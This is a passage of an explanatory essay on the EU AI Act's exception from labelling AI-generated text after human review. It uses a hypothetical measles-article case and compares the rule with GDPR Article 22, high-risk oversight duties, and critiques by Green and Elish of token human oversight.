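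The guidelines are slightly ambiguous about smaller changes. One sentence covers any use of AI to modify, supplement or reformulate an approved text, but the next ends the exception only after a "substantive" intervention. Running a spellchecker should be safe, since *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* (Garina, 2026) reports that the draft guidelines generally placed spellchecking and grammar correction outside Article 50. If that still holds, correcting spelling is not enough to turn a person's article into AI text or to make AI text a reviewed article.

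Translating a text with AI counts as more than correcting it. The Commission lists a human-written article that was translated by AI and then reviewed as an example of text that qualifies for the exception, which implies that an unreviewed translation does not. If the city used AI to translate its approved note into Polish, it would have to label the translation unless someone who reads Polish checked it.

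### Five minutes of polishing and an unread approval

In a hypothetical example, AI writes an 800-word article on measles vaccination for a regional news site. A junior employee with no health training spends five minutes improving the style, and an editor approves the article without reading it.

Article 50(4) applies because the site publishes the article to inform the public, and public health is on the Commission's list of matters of public interest. The junior's work is not human review, because the junior checked no facts and lacks relevant knowledge. The editor has the authority that editorial control requires but did not engage with the substance. The two steps together are also insufficient, because nobody considered whether the article was true. The company that owns the site holds editorial responsibility, but that meets only one of the two conditions for exemption, so the site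 must label the article.

Five minutes would hardly have been enough for a proper check anyway. Reading the article at 240 words a minute takes three minutes and twenty seconds, which leaves 100 seconds to look up every dose, date and study.

Small changes to the example can alter the result:

| What happens instead | Is a label required? |
|---|---|
| The junior has relevant training and checks the facts against their sources, and the editor still approves the article unread | Probably not |
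| The junior only polishes, and an editor who knows the subject checks the facts | No |
| A doctor reads the article, finds nothing odd and looks nothing up | Probably |
| A qualified reviewer checks the article, but nobody holds editorial responsibility | Yes |

The top row follows from the word "or" in the law. A text needs human review or editorial control, so a competent junior's check can be enough even if nobody senior reads the article. The California Court of Appeal was stricter with lawyers, who may not rely on a paralegal to read the cases they cite. The doctor's case is less certain because the guidelines don't define fact-checking. An expert may well recognise a wrong dose from memory, but can't tell from memory that a cited study doesn't exist.

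### What publishers have to record

The code of practice lists what publishers should keep on file. Independent experts drew it up, and the Commission published it on 10 June 2026, according to Munch (2026), in *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. Organisations that sign it and want to use the exception need:

- a policy for human review or editorial control before publication
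- the name, role and contact details of whoever holds editorial responsibility
- an overview of the procedures and staff that ensure adequate review

They must also publish contact details for the responsible person, organisation or function. They don't have to document the review of any individual text.

The draft that the European Commission (2026) released in March put more emphasis on proof than the final code does. It called for "minimal documentation" showing that the published texts had been reviewed. It listed much the same items as the final code, so the change may be smaller than it looks, but the final version makes clear that signatories don't need a record for each article.

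The guidelines require someone to check the facts in each text, but the code doesn't require evidence that anyone did. If an authority asked about the measles article, the site could supply a sensible policy, the editor's name and a list of staff, all accurate, without revealing that the editor never opened the file.

One reason for the lighter requirement is time, since a newsroom with 20 articles a day would spend 20 minutes on a log that took one minute per article. Detailed records could also expose confidential sources, and a log of ticked boxes would prove little. The code still lets publishers record more about the nature of a review, and a useful entry would name the reviewer and the source used to check each main claim. Such an entry would help an honest publisher show that somebody had checked an unedited draft and found it sound.

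News organisations that already follow media law and professional standards can rely on their existing procedures. It is unclear whether this holds if those procedures let editors approve articles unread. The exclusion of cursory approvals should still apply. But the Commission also states that its definitions are without prejudice to existing media procedures, so a publisher with lax procedures could try to argue that they are enough.

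Signing the code is voluntary. It had about 190 signatories by the end of July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-generated Content* page. Those who don't sign must show that their own measures are adequate, and Garina notes that signing doesn't guarantee compliance. Fines for breaking Article 50 can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) explains that enforcement can start only once a country has set up its supervisory authority, so the timing of fines depends partly on national governments.

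### Meaningful involvement in data protection law

Token reviewers were already a concern in data protection law. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions "based solely on automated processing". An organisation can therefore try to avoid the restriction by adding a person who approves whatever the software recommends.

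*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) describes how regulators responded. An EU advisory body of data protection authorities wrote that oversight must be meaningful "rather than just a token gesture". The UK's Information Commissioner's Office wrote that a decision doesn't escape Article 22 just because a person has "rubberstamped" it. Green finds three requirements in official guidance on meaningful involvement. Reviewers need the competence and authority to disagree with the system, need to understand how it works, and should weigh all the relevant information instead of depending on its output. A housing officer who refuses an applicant because of a low computer-generated score, without opening the application, would not meet these requirements.

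Some of the guidance also treats very frequent agreement with the system as a sign that the decision is effectively automated. But reviewers may agree often because the system is usually right, and judging doctors by how often they leave drafts unedited has the same weakness. A quota of disagreements could do harm, because people often override algorithms when they shouldn't.

### Oversight of high-risk systems

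Article 14 of the AI Act sets a separate standard for high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment, education and access to essential services. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) summarises what overseers of such a system must be able to do: understand its capacities and limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to competent, trained staff with enough authority.

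These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act in July 2026, and Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates. Stand-alone high-risk systems must comply from 2 December 2027, and those built into regulated products from 2 August 2028. Software that only drafts news articles would not normally count as high-risk.

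Inadequate human involvement has a different consequence under each rule:

| Rule | What it covers | If human involvement is inadequate |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 50(4) | Published AI text on matters of public interest | The publisher must label the text |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Significant decisions about individuals | The decision counts as automated, and the restrictions apply |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | High-risk AI systems | The lack of oversight is itself a breach |

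Article 14 concerns what overseers are able to do, whereas the labelling exception depends on what a reviewer did with a particular text. An employer could give a recruiter the knowledge and authority to override an AI's ranking of applicants, and the recruiter might still never override it. An editor's unused power to reject the measles article does not count towards the labelling exception.

### Green's case against oversight rules

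Green surveyed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that they share two flaws. People mostly can't do what the policies expect of them, because they defer to wrong recommendations and override right ones. As a result, the policies make flawed systems look safe enough to use. An agency can praise an algorithm for being more accurate than its staff, then answer criticism by pointing out that staff make the final decision.

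Green's examples include a Black man whom Detroit police arrested because of a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed "a horrible investigation" rather than the technology, and the department disciplined the detective. Yet the chief had also admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Better checking might have prevented this arrest, but Green argues that those who chose to use such a system were most responsible.

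In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) restate the objection for current AI. They use "humanwashing" for claims of human involvement that make a system sound safer than it is. They warn that nominal human involvement can take a decision outside the GDPR's rules on automated decisions. The GDPR's general right of access to personal data still applies to such decisions, so they go too far in suggesting that the people affected have no protection under the GDPR.

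Article 50(4) creates a similar temptation, since a publisher who claims human review can drop the label. The Commission's definition of review narrows this loophole, but misuse is hard to detect because the code requires little record-keeping.

The claim that people can't oversee machines is less convincing for text. Much of Green's evidence concerns predictions, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. A judge can't look up the answer in a document, but the housing note's reviewer can check the note against the survey. Human review has also removed many errors from speech-recognition notes and machine translations. Green's doubts are more convincing when no source can settle the question, such as whether a summary is balanced.

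Under Green's proposal, an agency would have to justify adopting an algorithm in writing, with evidence that any planned human oversight works, and the public would have to be able to review and approve the justification before the algorithm was adopted. A housing department could apply this to AI drafting by planting errors in trial drafts, measuring how many its reviewers caught, and publishing the result. If they caught one in ten, the department would have to change the process or not use the software for that kind of text. Article 50(4) requires no such test, so a publisher can meet the definition of review without knowing what share of errors its reviewers catch.

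### Blame without control

Madeleine Clare Elish's objection concerns the reviewer. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares people who work with automated systems to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. When the system fails, the nearest person takes the blame, even if they had little control over what happened. Newspapers blamed human error for the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators had made it worse by shutting off pumps, but the control room had no direct display of the cooling water level, and managers had ignored earlier problems with the filters.

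The junior employee in the measles example could easily end up in this position. The employer chose the software, assigned someone without health training and allowed five minutes. If the article gave a dangerous dose, the employer could truthfully say that a member of staff had edited it.

Legally, Article 50(4) places the duty to label on the organisation. Data protection law does something similar, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains in discussing a reviewer who approves 300 of an AI's proposals a day, including some to freeze customers' accounts. The organisation remains accountable for the frozen accounts, and the reviewer's approvals are evidence that the oversight was badly designed. Over an eight-hour day, each proposal would get

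480 / 300 = 1.6 minutes.

These rules don't stop an employer from disciplining the reviewer or newspapers from naming them. Elish writes mainly about public blame, which may fall on someone who isn't legally liable.

Not every reviewer who gets the blame is in a moral crumple zone. The editor who approved the measles article unread could have read it, sent it to someone with medical knowledge or refused to publish it. Blame is fair if the editor had time for any of these, but if the company expected the editor to approve fifty articles a day, much of the blame belongs to whoever set that target. Elish accepts that it is reasonable to hold people accountable, because machines can't be accountable in ways that serve justice, but she is concerned about cases where people's responsibility doesn't match their control.

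### Whether responsibility pays for better checking

Supporters of named responsibility can reply to both critics that someone who must answer for errors has a reason to pay for finding them. Suppose 5% of a site's articles contain a serious error, and twenty more minutes of checking would cost €10 per article and raise the detection rate from 10% to 60%. For 1,000 articles, the site would spend €10,000 to stop 25 more errors, or €400 per error. A publisher who expects a published error to cost more than that in corrections, complaints and lost readers should pay for the check. The numbers are illustrative, but they show why responsibility has to rest with someone who controls the budget, since a junior employee may dread making a mistake but can't authorise the extra twenty minutes.

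A responsible publisher can also do things that a frightened reviewer can't, such as buying software that links each claim to its source or publishing fewer articles. This partly answers Green, because the pressure falls on the people who choose the system. It also relies less on accountability making individual reviewers more vigilant, an effect for which experiments found mixed results.

Article 50(4) adds less to this incentive than its fines suggest, because they apply to missing labels, not to errors such as a wrong dose. A publisher can avoid them by labelling every AI article and checking none. The rule encourages checking only if the publisher wants to publish without a label. If the measles site expects the label to cost it more than €10 in lost readers per article, that alone justifies the twenty-minute check. If readers stop minding the labels, that incentive will disappear, leaving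 the cost of errors as the reason to check.
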